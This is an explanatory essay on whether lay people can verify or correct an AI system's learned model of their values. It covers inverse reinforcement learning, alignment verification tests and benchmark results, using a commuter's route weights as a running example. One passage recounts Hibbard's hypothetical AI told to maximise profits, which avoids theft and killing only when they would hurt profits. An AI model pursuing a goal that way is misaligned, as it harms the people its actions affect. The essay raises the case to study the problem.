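# Whether lay people can approve or correct what an AI has learned about their values

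## What it means to approve or correct a learned model of one's values

A commuter uses an AI system to plan her drive to work. Over several months she keeps choosing the main road over a shorter lane with blind bends, and she asks the system which hours are safest in fog. The system infers that she ranks safety above speed. It shows her the sentence "You would rather arrive safely than early" and asks whether that is right. She can approve the sentence or correct it.

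A value model is the system's stored estimate of what a person or group cares about, and how much. It may consist of numbers, text or a trained network. A person approves the model when she judges that the displayed version represents her well enough for the system to act on it. A correction is any input meant to change the model, such as a flat rejection, a demonstration or an edit.

It is useful to ask people to approve or correct a learned model of their values because a record of their past behaviour can mislead. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) imagine a digital assistant that answers its owner's mail. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The owner has refused such requests before, and the assistant, which has those precedents but not the values behind them, politely refuses this one too. The owner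 would have granted it, because in this case care for the student outweighed the rule.

The person who checks such a model is usually a lay stakeholder, someone affected by the system who has no training in machine learning or ethics. If she says "yes, that is me" or "no, change this," how strong is that as evidence of whether the model is right?

### Values, preferences and beliefs

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. Psychologists mostly use the word in this sense. Safety is a value in this sense because it can matter on the road, at work and in the choice of a bank. A preference is narrower and ranks particular options, such as one road above another. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) defines a value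 as what someone considers important, a belief as what she considers true, and a preference as what she chooses over something else.

The commuter's preference for the main road comes from a value and a belief together. She cares about safety, and she believes the lane is dangerous. If the council straightens the lane, her preference may flip while her values stay where they were. (The vocabulary is not quite settled. Schwartz himself counts values as a kind of belief, one closely tied to feeling.)

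The same preference can also come from very different values. Schwartz's example is a survey respondent who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the country's most important goal. Most people who choose it are presumably tolerant and open to ideas, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government could also choose it. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, write that values give rise to goals in a particular situation, and that preferences follow from both. They add that someone who inspects a goal may not see which value produced it.

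AI researchers often conflate these levels. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The general pattern is clear, but the exact percentages are less certain. The sample came from papers citing four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, so it leaned towards preferences, and pairs of annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value.

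People do not always endorse their own preferences, so agreeing that a model describes them accurately is different from wanting an AI to act on it. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of what AI systems might align with, separates the preferences a person's behaviour reveals from what she would want if she were rational and informed, and notes that people have preferences for things that harm them. Someone who sees "you put work before sleep" may say yes because it describes her accurately, but she may not want an assistant to schedule her week by it.

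### How a system learns what someone values

One way is to watch what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a rule that scores outcomes and searches for behaviour that scores well. Researchers call that rule a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the search the other way: the system starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been the best choice. Ng and Russell first formalised the task, as *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts. The space of possible reward functions is enormous, so researchers commonly restrict it to a weighted sum, a form that *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) credits to Abbeel and Ng:

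R(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome or a piece of behaviour, such as taking a certain road, and R(x) is its score. Each φ (the Greek letter phi) is a feature, something that may matter, and φ₁(x) is how much x has of the first feature. Each w is a weight, which is how much its feature counts in the score. There are n features.

Suppose the main road rates 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for speed, and the lane rates 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for speed. With a weight of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on speed, the main road wins by 0.75 to 0.62. With equal weights, the lane wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If the two weights must add up to one, the commuter's choice of the main road implies that the weight on safety is more than about 0.56, but it is consistent with both 0.6 and 0.95. A driver with a weight of 0.95 would accept a very long detour for slightly more safety, which the commuter might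 find absurd.

More choices between more roads would narrow the range, but behaviour alone never fully settles the matter. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" because many reward functions explain the same behaviour, including a trivial one that scores everything at zero. Asking the person a question could supply some of the missing information.

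The method also makes two assumptions. It commonly treats the observed person as an expert who acts optimally for her goals, and it takes the list of features as given. If the commuter drives the main road because it passes a good bakery, and no feature represents bakeries, the system will attribute her choice to caution instead.

Another approach learns from comparisons. A language model produces two responses to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and developers use many such picks to train a reward model to give the preferred responses higher scores. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the rater's picks. A reward model trained on comparisons is typically a neural network, which has no entry for "safety" that a lay person could look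 up, so developers must find another way to show her what it has learned.

A reward model also tends to describe a pool of raters rather than the person who later uses the product. Only 29 of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read gave the size of the pool, and most of those pools had fewer than 100 people. One team that Smart and colleagues quote acknowledged that its method aligned GPT-3, an early large language model, with the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

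A language model can also infer values from conversation, without any choices or ratings. In a month-long chatbot study, Yun and colleagues had a language model read participants' casual messages, pick out the topics that seemed to matter, and predict each person's answers to a values questionnaire. Such a model might, for instance, infer a concern for security and for control over resources from remarks about being sick of taxes and working hard. The result is text and a few scores, which a lay person can read, but it depends heavily on what she happened to bring up.

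### The cycle of learning, display and correction

All these methods can be part of the same cycle, in which the system learns a value model and displays it, the person judges the display and corrects it if she objects, and the system updates the model. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes this as alignment in two directions, in which the AI infers and represents a person's values while she interprets, accepts, revises or rejects what it shows her. The cycle can repeat, and McKinlay and colleagues, after reviewing 172 papers, define value alignment itself as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents.

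A system can show a person what it has learned about her values as a set of weights, a written summary, a sample of what it would do, or answers given in her name. Each of these leaves something out. For example, the summary "You would rather arrive safely than early" is equally true of a model with a safety weight of 0.6 and one with a weight of 0.95. A commuter may sincerely approve that sentence and then be sent on a forty-minute detour, because the system acts on the weight, which the sentence didn't specify.

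Corrections can go wrong in a similar way. If she replies "I do care about speed as well", the system has to turn that remark into a change of weights, and it may speed up every journey when she meant only the school run.

### Four tests of a meaningful verdict

For an approval or a correction to be meaningful, four things have to hold:

1. The person understands the display.
2. She rejects wrong models more often than right ones.
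3. Her correction moves the model the way she intended.
4. The verdict is her own and not a product of the display.

The commuter understands the display, in this sense, if she can tell roughly what the system would do because of it. Finding the words clear is not enough. Her impression that the system "gets" her is different, and researchers can measure it separately. Hegemann and colleagues built a 13-item questionnaire to measure that impression, using ratings from 607 people, and then checked its structure on another 259. They call the impression *perceived* value alignment because users can judge a system only by the behaviour they observe, not by its internal objectives.

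People's approval is evidence that a model is right only if they reject wrong models more often than right ones, an ability called discrimination. Suppose half of all displayed models are right, and people approve 90% of the right ones. If they also approve 80% of the wrong ones, about 53% of approved models are right, compared with 50% of all displayed models. If they approve only 20% of the wrong ones, the figure rises to about 82%. A developer's report that nine in ten users agreed with their profiles is therefore little evidence that the profiles are right unless those users have also been tested with wrong profiles.

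A person can be good at telling an accurate model of her values from an inaccurate one and still be unable to correct it. She may know that the model is wrong without knowing which weight to change, or she may change the right weight and unintentionally alter something else. Testing a correction means comparing the model before and after the change with what she was trying to achieve.

The requirement that the verdict be her own is the hardest to check. Yun and colleagues report that some participants in the chatbot study found the AI's written reasoning so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot. Some of these revisions may be correct, since people do learn true things about themselves from others. But reasoning that persuasive might also convince people when it is wrong, which would make their approval poor evidence that the model is accurate.

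### What studies use in place of true values

To test whether people reject wrong models of their values, a researcher needs to know which models are wrong. There is no record of a real person's values to check a model against. Researchers can only infer values from what someone does or says in particular situations, and each action or statement can be interpreted in more than one way. They cannot rely on the person's own judgment of the model either, because the study is testing whether that judgment is reliable.

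Studies of simulated agents avoid this difficulty. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) describes a popular measure called inverse learning error. It is how much more reward the expert's best behaviour earns than the behaviour derived from the learned reward function, with both scored by the true reward function. Researchers can calculate it only if they have the true reward function written down. Studies with people have to use questionnaires, later choices or goals that the experimenter assigns instead.

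The most relevant questionnaire here is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on Schwartz's theory of values. The theory originally arranged ten basic values, including security, achievement, benevolence and tradition, in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, share a motive. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when pursuing one's own success gets in the way of helping others, which it tends to do. The theory characterises a person by how she ranks the values, since almost everyone will agree that most of the ten are good.

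Respondents to the questionnaire read short portraits of other people, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and say how much like them each person is, choosing from six answers that range from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". They are never asked about values by name. Researchers convert the answers into scores and usually adjust for each respondent's average, because some people say they are like nearly everyone described. The current version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 portraits, three for each of 19 more narrowly defined values.

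The questionnaire has known limits as a yardstick. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports reliabilities from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for care for nature, where reliability measures how consistent the answers about one value are with each other and has a maximum of 1. Schwartz compared an earlier version with his own older survey of the same ten values, using Israeli students, and the two correlated at 0.67 for security but only 0.44 for conformity. So when a learned model and the questionnaire disagree, the error may be in the questionnaire.

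Schwartz also addresses the worry that people merely pay lip service to values, pointing out that scores relate as predicted to voting, consumer purchases, choice of university course and other behaviour. This is good evidence that the scores are meaningful across a population, but it doesn't show that any one person's profile is accurate. Using the scores to study approval raises another problem, because the survey question, "How much like you is this person?", is very nearly the one people answer when a system shows them a model of their values. Someone too ready to see herself in a description could answer both wrongly.

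A learned model could instead be checked against people's later choices, which doesn't rely on how they describe themselves. Yun and colleagues suggest behaviour, such as how people allocate resources or when they seek help, as an alternative baseline. But the system learned from people's choices in the first place, and later choices are just as ambiguous. Reading the model's description may also change how people behave. For example, someone who has just read that she is a cautious driver may drive cautiously for a week.

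Experimenters can avoid the problem by assigning participants goals, such as treating safety as twice as important as speed. The experimenters then know the right answer exactly and can count every wrong model that participants approve. But participants are checking the display against a short instruction they have just read. They may do that very well and still miss the same error in a model of their own values, which nobody has written down for them.

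## Why people might check a model they could not have written

The commuter could not have written down how much weight she gives to safety and how much to speed. Asking her to check the weights a system has learned makes sense only if checking is easier than writing. The usual case for thinking so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot state their values in full.
2. They can often recognise a good or bad description of their values, or a good or bad decision made for them.
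3. A system that learns from them can supply the detail they leave out.
4. So people need only approve the broad model, and the system can fill in the rest.

Different writers defend different parts of this. The premises are fairly plausible, but the conclusion needs more than they provide.

### The argument from recognition

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no set of rules can adequately describe human values, and that AI systems should therefore learn them statistically. One difficulty is that people care about far more things than they ever mention. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never run away from one, so his behaviour doesn't reveal the preference, and he probably wouldn't think to list it.

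The idea that people can recognise what they can't specify appears early in work on learning from feedback. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had a system learn a reward function from people's choices between short video clips of a simulated agent. One advantage they list is that the method handles tasks "for which we can only recognize the desired behavior". Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough to learn most of the tasks they tried. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) likewise says that trainers who find a task too difficult to demonstrate can typically still recognise good behaviour.

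This is good evidence that people can judge a decision, but weaker evidence that they can judge a description of their values. Someone comparing two clips can see everything she needs to see, but to judge the statement "you put safety first", she has to imagine how a system would apply it on roads she hasn't driven yet. The ability to judge decisions also has limits, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that human feedback may become unreliable once models begin to surpass the people supervising them.

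As for supplying the detail, de Font-Reaulx has the most developed argument. He thinks human values look messier than they are, because people want many things only as a means to others. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. She doesn't enjoy being vaccinated. She wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help. A system that understood this could infer that she would also welcome other ways of avoiding the flu, without ever having seen her choose one. He writes the value V of an outcome o as

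V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Each x is another outcome that o makes more or less likely, and Impact(o, x) is the resulting difference in expected value. Suppose Miriam values getting the flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so vaccination is worth 6 to her even if r(o) is zero.

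If this is right, a few basic values are enough to infer many others. De Font-Reaulx points out that people make such inferences about each other all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either. More capable systems should be better at these inferences. *Value learning*, an entry in a forum wiki, describes learning values as unusual among alignment techniques because it improves as capabilities increase.

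However, the inference depends on beliefs as well as values, as the commuter's choice of road did. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do for someone who smokes only because he wrongly believes it is harmless. The smoker could sincerely approve the statement "you value your health" and still be surprised when his assistant refuses to order cigarettes.

De Font-Reaulx also explains why approving the broad model isn't enough. A learned model can agree with every value a person has communicated and still assign any value to everything else. Approval covers the communicated values, but the rest depends on how well the system makes inferences. Hibbard imagines a case where the rest goes badly. The chief executive of Omniscience has an AI whose model of society is too complex for any human to follow. He can't guide it in detail, so he tells it to maximise profits. A human manager would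 assume that this excludes theft and killing, but the AI avoids them only if they would reduce profits. The executive does want profits, and would probably have approved a model that ranked them first.

### The argument from authority

Another reason to consult people doesn't depend on their being good judges. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-AI Complementarity* that human preferences are an area where humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. If a system concluded that the commuter cares about scenery above all, she might still deny it after careful thought and with all the relevant facts. It is hard to see what would then make the system right. On this view, her endorsement is part of what makes a model of her values correct.

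People's authority over their own values can only be part of the explanation. If every "yes" made a model correct, nobody could approve a wrong one, and testing whether people notice errors would be pointless. People answer in a hurry, misread sentences and change their minds. Their verdicts can also conflict. A commuter might approve a summary of her values on Monday, then on Tuesday reject a route that follows from it. Her authority doesn't settle which verdict counts. The rejection is usually more informative, because the summary would also have fitted many other routes.

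A good enough system might predict what a person would say on reflection without asking her about any particular question, but someone would still have to check its predictions against what she actually says. Jain and colleagues add that human values keep changing, so a predictor that was accurate last year may not be accurate now. They expect people's role to shift from rating individual outputs to training and evaluating the AI systems that do the rating.

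Authority over values also doesn't make anyone a good judge of facts. The commuter is the authority on how much safety matters to her, but she can be wrong about whether the lane is dangerous. Jain and colleagues had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a wider range of tasks and found that on only 8.9% of items were people right and the AI wrong. Combining the two sets of judgements in a simple way improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

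A person who approves the statement "this route suits you because it is safer" is judging both whether the route is safer and whether safety is a good reason to choose it. Her approval carries special weight on the second question and much less on the first.

### The same ranking can lead to different decisions

Suppose the commuter's true weights are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for low cost, but the system has learned 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It shows her a ranking of her values, with safety first, then speed, then low cost. She correctly agrees, because both sets of weights give that order.

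Now the system has to choose a route:

| Route | Safety | Speed | Thrift | Score with her true weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Under her own weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.73, and B scores 0.67. The learned weights reverse the order, giving B 0.76 and A 0.68, so the system wrongly chooses B even though the statement she approved about her values is true.

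Many other sets of weights also put safety first, speed second and thrift third. If they are all equally likely, about 52% of them favour A and 48% favour B, so the approved ranking leaves the choice close to a coin toss. If the learned weights moved gradually towards her true ones, the decision would switch to A once the weight on safety fell below about 0.59. Probably nobody can tell by introspection whether safety counts for 0.57 or 0.61 of what she cares about.

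Choosing B loses her only 0.06 on her own scale, and she might never notice. But the same approved ranking also allows larger errors. For example, route C might be very safe but slow and expensive, scoring 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, while route D is fast and cheap but less safe, scoring 0.4, 1.0 and 1.0. She prefers D by 0.70 to 0.50. Under the learned weights, C wins by 0.66 to 0.58, so she loses 0.20 on her own scale.

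### Testing a model with a few well-chosen questions

Approving the ranking failed as a test because it didn't distinguish her weights from the learned ones. One question about A and B would have done so. Can a tester find a small set of such questions that catches every wrong model?

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) try to answer this in *Value Alignment Verification*. They want something like a driving test, a short set of questions that a person could give to any robot. They call a robot exactly aligned with a person if it always does what is best according to her reward function. It doesn't need to have the same weights, since a robot that doubled all of the commuter's weights would still take the same roads.

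At each point where the robot has to decide, the test pairs an action that is best by the person's reward function with one that isn't. Each action has a list of totals, showing how much of every feature the robot can expect if it takes that action and then does the best thing from there on. Subtracting the second action's list from the first's gives one row of the test. The robot passes that row if multiplying each difference by its own weight for that feature, then adding the results, gives a number greater than zero.

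The differences between A and B are −0.3 for safety, 0.5 for speed and 0.3 for thrift. The commuter's true weights give 0.06, which passes, but the learned weights give −0.08, which fails.

Brown and colleagues stack all the rows into a matrix, Δ. Writing w′ for the robot's weights, the whole test is then

Δw′ > 0

where every row has to come out positive. Zero isn't good enough. A robot whose weights were all zero would be indifferent between every action, so its weights would be consistent with driving well and equally consistent with driving into a river.

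Many of the rows are unnecessary. In the example, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer D to C, as long as her weights are positive and add up to one. So a tester who has asked about A and B learns nothing more from asking about C and D. Brown and colleagues remove redundant rows like this by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, and the resulting tests can be very short. In one of their examples, a robot on a small grid gets 50 points for reaching a green square, loses 1 for every white square and loses 50 for every blue square, which is water. The tester needs to ask only two questions: whether the robot would rather reach the green square than wander over more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than water.

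This guarantee is exact, but it requires that:

- The tester knows her own reward function.
- The robot acts rationally on a reward function of its own.
- Both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features.
- The tester can find out the robot's weights, scores or preferences, and not just watch what it does.

The last condition matters because no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, as Brown and colleagues prove. For example, a robot that acts at random might happen to do the right thing every time it is observed.

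They also prove that a tester who can build any environment she likes needs only two to check a rational robot, within a chosen margin of error, across infinitely many environments that share the same reward function. In each test environment, the robot can stay where it is or gamble between the best and the worst state. By the tester's own scores, the odds are slightly too poor to be worth taking in the first environment and just good enough in the second. If the robot stays put in the first and gambles in the second, its score for each state must be close to hers. But the two tests are demanding, because the tester has to know what every state is worth to her and see what the robot would do in each one.

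The argument from recognition applies to people who don't know their reward function exactly, since anyone who did could have written the model herself. Brown and colleagues treat this as the case of implicit values, where the person can say which of two trajectories she prefers but can't say why in numbers. A system first asks her for many such preferences and estimates her weights from them. It then turns her answers into the test, dropping duplicates, redundant questions, and questions where the two options seem nearly equal to her, since a robot could disagree about those and still serve her well. The guarantee here is only approximate, and it depends on how good her answers were.

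In a driving simulation with artificial "people" whose reward functions the researchers knew, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one needed only six questions. More preferences improved accuracy, but the gains were minimal beyond 50.

With real human preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would have scored roughly 50%, because the researchers had tried to make about half of the candidates aligned. The pilot was small, and the researchers supplied the preferences themselves. They also had no independent record of the right answers, so they looked at the best trajectory under each candidate reward function and called the candidate aligned if the driving looked reasonable. Brown and colleagues admit that this procedure is unjustified, since a reward function can produce sensible driving on one stretch of road and terrible driving in a situation the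 trajectory never reaches. The 72% therefore partly measures how well one set of human judgements agreed with another. It is some evidence that the approach can work with people, but very little evidence of how well it would work with lay people.

The person and the system may also lack the shared features that checking requires. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) shows formally that a system can systematically infer the wrong values if it wrongly assumes that a person sees a situation in the same terms as it does. For example, "safety" might mean a low accident rate to the system, while the commuter also means not having to walk through an unlit car park. She would then approve "safety matters most to you" for a reason the system doesn't represent. Rane and colleagues propose inferring the person's concepts and values together, and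 they found that human participants do reason about the concepts behind someone's actions.

Brown and colleagues reply that features can be arbitrarily complex, that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's input, and that an imperfect set of features may still produce a useful test. These points may be true, but they don't restore the exact guarantee.

### When every past choice fits

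People might instead decide whether to approve a system by looking at its record. If it had correctly predicted all of someone's last forty choices, she would have good reason to think it had learned what she values, though it could have predicted them all for the wrong reason.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, even if she has to wait longer for an appointment. By coincidence, all these doctors work in family medicine. A healthcare assistant could learn that she values having a say in her treatment, or that she likes family doctors. Both explanations fit every choice she has made, but only the first will help her if she later needs a specialist.

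The benchmark deliberately creates this coincidence and then removes it. A language model reads examples in which a user always prefers, say, an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. It must then predict whether the user will choose an agent that avoids harm but writes informally or one that promotes justice but writes formally. The model has followed the value if it predicts the first, and the writing style if it predicts the second.

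The values came from Schwartz's theory and the moral philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties. The superficial features, such as formal or informal address, came from GPT-4o, and the researchers kept those that human raters considered shallow and fairly neutral.

People could usually match options to values when Ashkinaze and colleagues checked the materials. In one study, participants learned which of two values a user cared about more, then predicted which of two unlabelled options the user would pick. They chose the option that matched the value in 182 of 200 trials (91%). In another, participants learned the two combinations of value and superficial feature that the options were meant to express, then matched each option to its combination. They were right in 205 of 210 trials (98%).

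These percentages support the claim that people can recognise a decision that serves a given value. But the participants were told the value. They weren't asked to work it out from a series of past choices or to judge a description of their own values, so the percentages don't measure how well people would do at either task.

The language models had the harder task of inferring the value from choices. Across nine models and more than 100,000 answers, they followed it only 30% of the time, and every model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Forty examples were no better than a handful, because each new example fitted both explanations equally well. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the rate to 25%, apparently because the superficial features kept coming up in their reasoning. Telling them explicitly to follow the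 deeper value raised the rate only to 33%.

Not every remaining answer should be counted as a mistake, because the examples are ambiguous and some people do choose their AI agents for their tone. In real life a value and a superficial feature rarely coincide perfectly, so Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their design as a worst case. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better. Still, the explicit instruction should have removed most of the ambiguity, and it hardly helped. The models did much better when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so their main difficulty seems to be working out the value from the choices.

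Someone asked to approve a model may not be able to tell, even from a perfect record, whether it has learned her values or something that happened to accompany them. The patient can't spot the difference in a list of her past appointments, but she would spot it at once if the assistant recommended a family doctor who rushes over a heart specialist who explains everything.

### Can better questions rescue the argument?

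It would help a great deal if the system showed people the consequences of a model as well as the ranking. The commuter could have objected if she had seen that the ranking she approved led to route B when A was available.

She would need to see both routes, though. B scores a respectable 0.67 by her own weights, so she might well accept it if she saw it alone. Someone also has to choose which consequences to show. Comparing A and B reveals the most about her weights, but they score so closely for her that she could easily choose wrongly. C and D are much easier to tell apart, and comparing them would still show that the learned weights are wrong. However, it would miss some smaller errors, since weights of 0.62, 0.20 and 0.18 correctly favour D over C but still favour B over A.

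Brown and colleagues found the same trade-off in their pilot. Dropping some questions about nearly equal options made the test more accurate, because it stopped failing good candidates over noisy answers, but dropping too many let bad candidates through.

People's accuracy also depends on what else the system shows them. When Jain and colleagues gave human fact-checkers an AI assistant's verdict and reasoning, the fact-checkers became less accurate on the sentences that the assistant had got wrong. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant was right and did not measurably lower it where the assistant was wrong. Later, when the fact-checkers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. The fact-checkers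 were judging facts rather than values, but the results suggest that a system should show the commuter the two routes before it shows any argument for one of them.

Instead of using a single set of weights, the system could treat her approval as ruling out some sets and remain uncertain about the rest, but this doesn't help much if it just averages over them. Suppose it gives equal probability to her true weights and the ones it learned. The average weights are then 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and B still scores higher than A, by 0.715 to 0.705. The system would switch to A only if it gave her true weights a probability above about 57%.

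Uncertainty is useful when it leads the system to ask questions. If the commuter reliably answers a question about A and B, the system will choose a route worth 0.745 on average, compared with 0.715 without asking. The question is therefore worth asking if the burden on her, in time and annoyance, is less than 0.03. This calculation assumes that her real values are among those the system considers. If she cares about the unlit car park but none of them includes it, the system can become very confident in the wrong values.

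The remaining suggestion is to ask people again in hard cases. Jain and colleagues' results give some idea of how well this can work. They measured their AI rater's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and seeing how often the valid answers agreed. They then gave people the 280 sentences on which confidence was 62% or lower. On these sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts there and AI verdicts everywhere else raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Giving the raters search results and evidence raised it to 91.3%.

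That is a real improvement, but it misses many errors. The AI made roughly 236 mistakes on the full set of sentences, and only about 110 of them were among the 280 sentences it was unsure about. More than half of its mistakes therefore never reached a person, because they were on sentences the AI was confident about.

Confident mistakes may be harder to catch when they concern values. The Deep Value Benchmark didn't measure confidence, but a system that has seen forty choices all favoring family doctors may have no basis for flagging the next appointment as a hard case. Asking a second AI system might not help either, since pairs of models in the benchmark gave the same answer 74% of the time on average.

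A system that consults a person only when its confidence is low should also check some high-confidence cases with them. It could pick a few at random, and it could also look for new situations where one of two things that have always gone together in the person's choices appears without the other. McKinlay and colleagues conclude that alignment needs regular monitoring throughout a system's lifetime. Either kind of check would take more of the person's time than a single approval at the start.

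## How a system can show people what it has learned

How much a person can check in the time she is willing to spend depends on what the system shows her. The commuter's system has learned weights of 0.7 for safety, 0.2 for speed and 0.1 for thrift. It could print these weights, describe them in a sentence, show her some routes it would choose, ask her a question, or explain the score it gave one road.

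*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) divides displays into explicit and implicit ones. An explicit display is a signal that a system deliberately extracts from its model, such as a highlighted region on a screen. An implicit display is behaviour that the person observes anyway while teaching the system, and it need not be visible. In one of the studies reviewed, a leg exoskeleton tries out different gaits and updates them from the wearer's feedback, so she feels in her legs what it has learned.

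### Weights and summaries

The most direct display is a list or bar chart of the weights. This takes almost no computation and shows the person every number that goes into a score. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) points out that there may be too many features to think about at once, and that the features may mean nothing to a lay person. Even someone who understands every weight may not be able to predict what the system will do.

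A chart of weights also leaves out the scales of the features. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated car a weight of −64 for being close to another car, −1 for departing from its initial speed, −0.5 for falling short of its goal, and −0.1 each for turning and for changing speed. They chose these weights to produce a car that is "not overly cautious" about other cars, but a reader who saw them in a bar chart might expect the car to keep well away from traffic. The −64 can't be compared with the other weights because they put the other four features on a common scale from 0 to 1, but not closeness.

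A common scale doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose every road near the commuter's home rates between 0.85 and 0.90 for safety, while speed varies from 0.2 to 0.9. Safety has the tallest bar, but it can change a road's score by at most 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, while speed can change it by up to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. If the roads cost about the same, speed will decide most of her journeys. A better chart would show each weight multiplied by how much its feature varies among the roads she uses.

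A plain-language summary is easier to read. The system can fill in a template from the weights, or a language model can write the text. A sentence leaves out the numbers, but it can express things that a bar chart can't, such as a condition ("except on the school run") or a doubt.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot states in a sentence what it is unsure about. In one example, a robot arm learns how to carry a coffee cup across a table from a person's demonstrations. She always keeps the cup upright, but sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The system measures how much each feature varies across her demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the arm either was or wasn't trying to optimise that feature. If distance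 to the laptop varies as much as it does when the arm ignores it, the robot says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for more demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with 12 people, most of whom had some experience with robots. The robot asked for new demonstrations without giving any context, after performing the movement it had learned, or by naming the feature it was unsure about. When it named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function by an average of 0.021 on a normalised scale. The other two methods made it slightly worse, by 0.018 with no context and 0.016 after the robot performed the movement.

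Watching the robot therefore helped people no more than being told nothing. The named feature was always the right one because the researchers had chosen it, whereas a real system would sometimes name the wrong one. When the robot named a feature, the learning algorithm also gave that feature extra weight, so the gain came from the sentence and the algorithm together.

### Choosing behaviour that reveals the weights

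In Merker and colleagues' study, people who watched the robot had to find the problem themselves in a single movement. Sample behaviour can be more useful if the system chooses the situation well. The system shows the person what it would do in that situation, but not its weights or what it would do elsewhere. On an empty motorway, for example, a cautious car and an aggressive one both stay in lane at the speed limit, so a passenger can't tell which she is in.

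A system can show people the situations in which it estimates that the wrong action would have the worst consequences. Sanneman and Shah describe this method, which researchers call policy summarisation. The examples it produces are dramatic but not always the most revealing, since two self-driving cars that had learned different values would both brake for a wall.

Huang and colleagues instead choose examples by modelling the person who watches. They treat her as someone doing inverse reinforcement learning on the system: she sees what it does and infers which weights would explain it. If w is a possible set of weights and x is the behaviour she has just seen, her belief changes according to Bayes' rule:

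P(w | x) ∝ P(x | w) × P(w)

P(w) is how probable she thought those weights were beforehand, and P(x | w) is how well they explain the behaviour. The system simulates many situations and picks the one in which its behaviour would most increase her belief in its actual weights. It then adds more examples in the same way, one at a time, until another wouldn't help or it has ten.

Suppose the commuter thinks the system is equally likely to be using any of three sets of weights for safety, speed and thrift: its actual weights (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), her own (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) or a compromise (0.62, 0.20 and 0.18). If the system shows her that it prefers route B to route A, she can rule out only her own weights, because the compromise also favours B. The system should first show her that it prefers the very safe but slow and expensive route C to the faster, cheaper route D, because she can then rule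 out both her own weights and the compromise.

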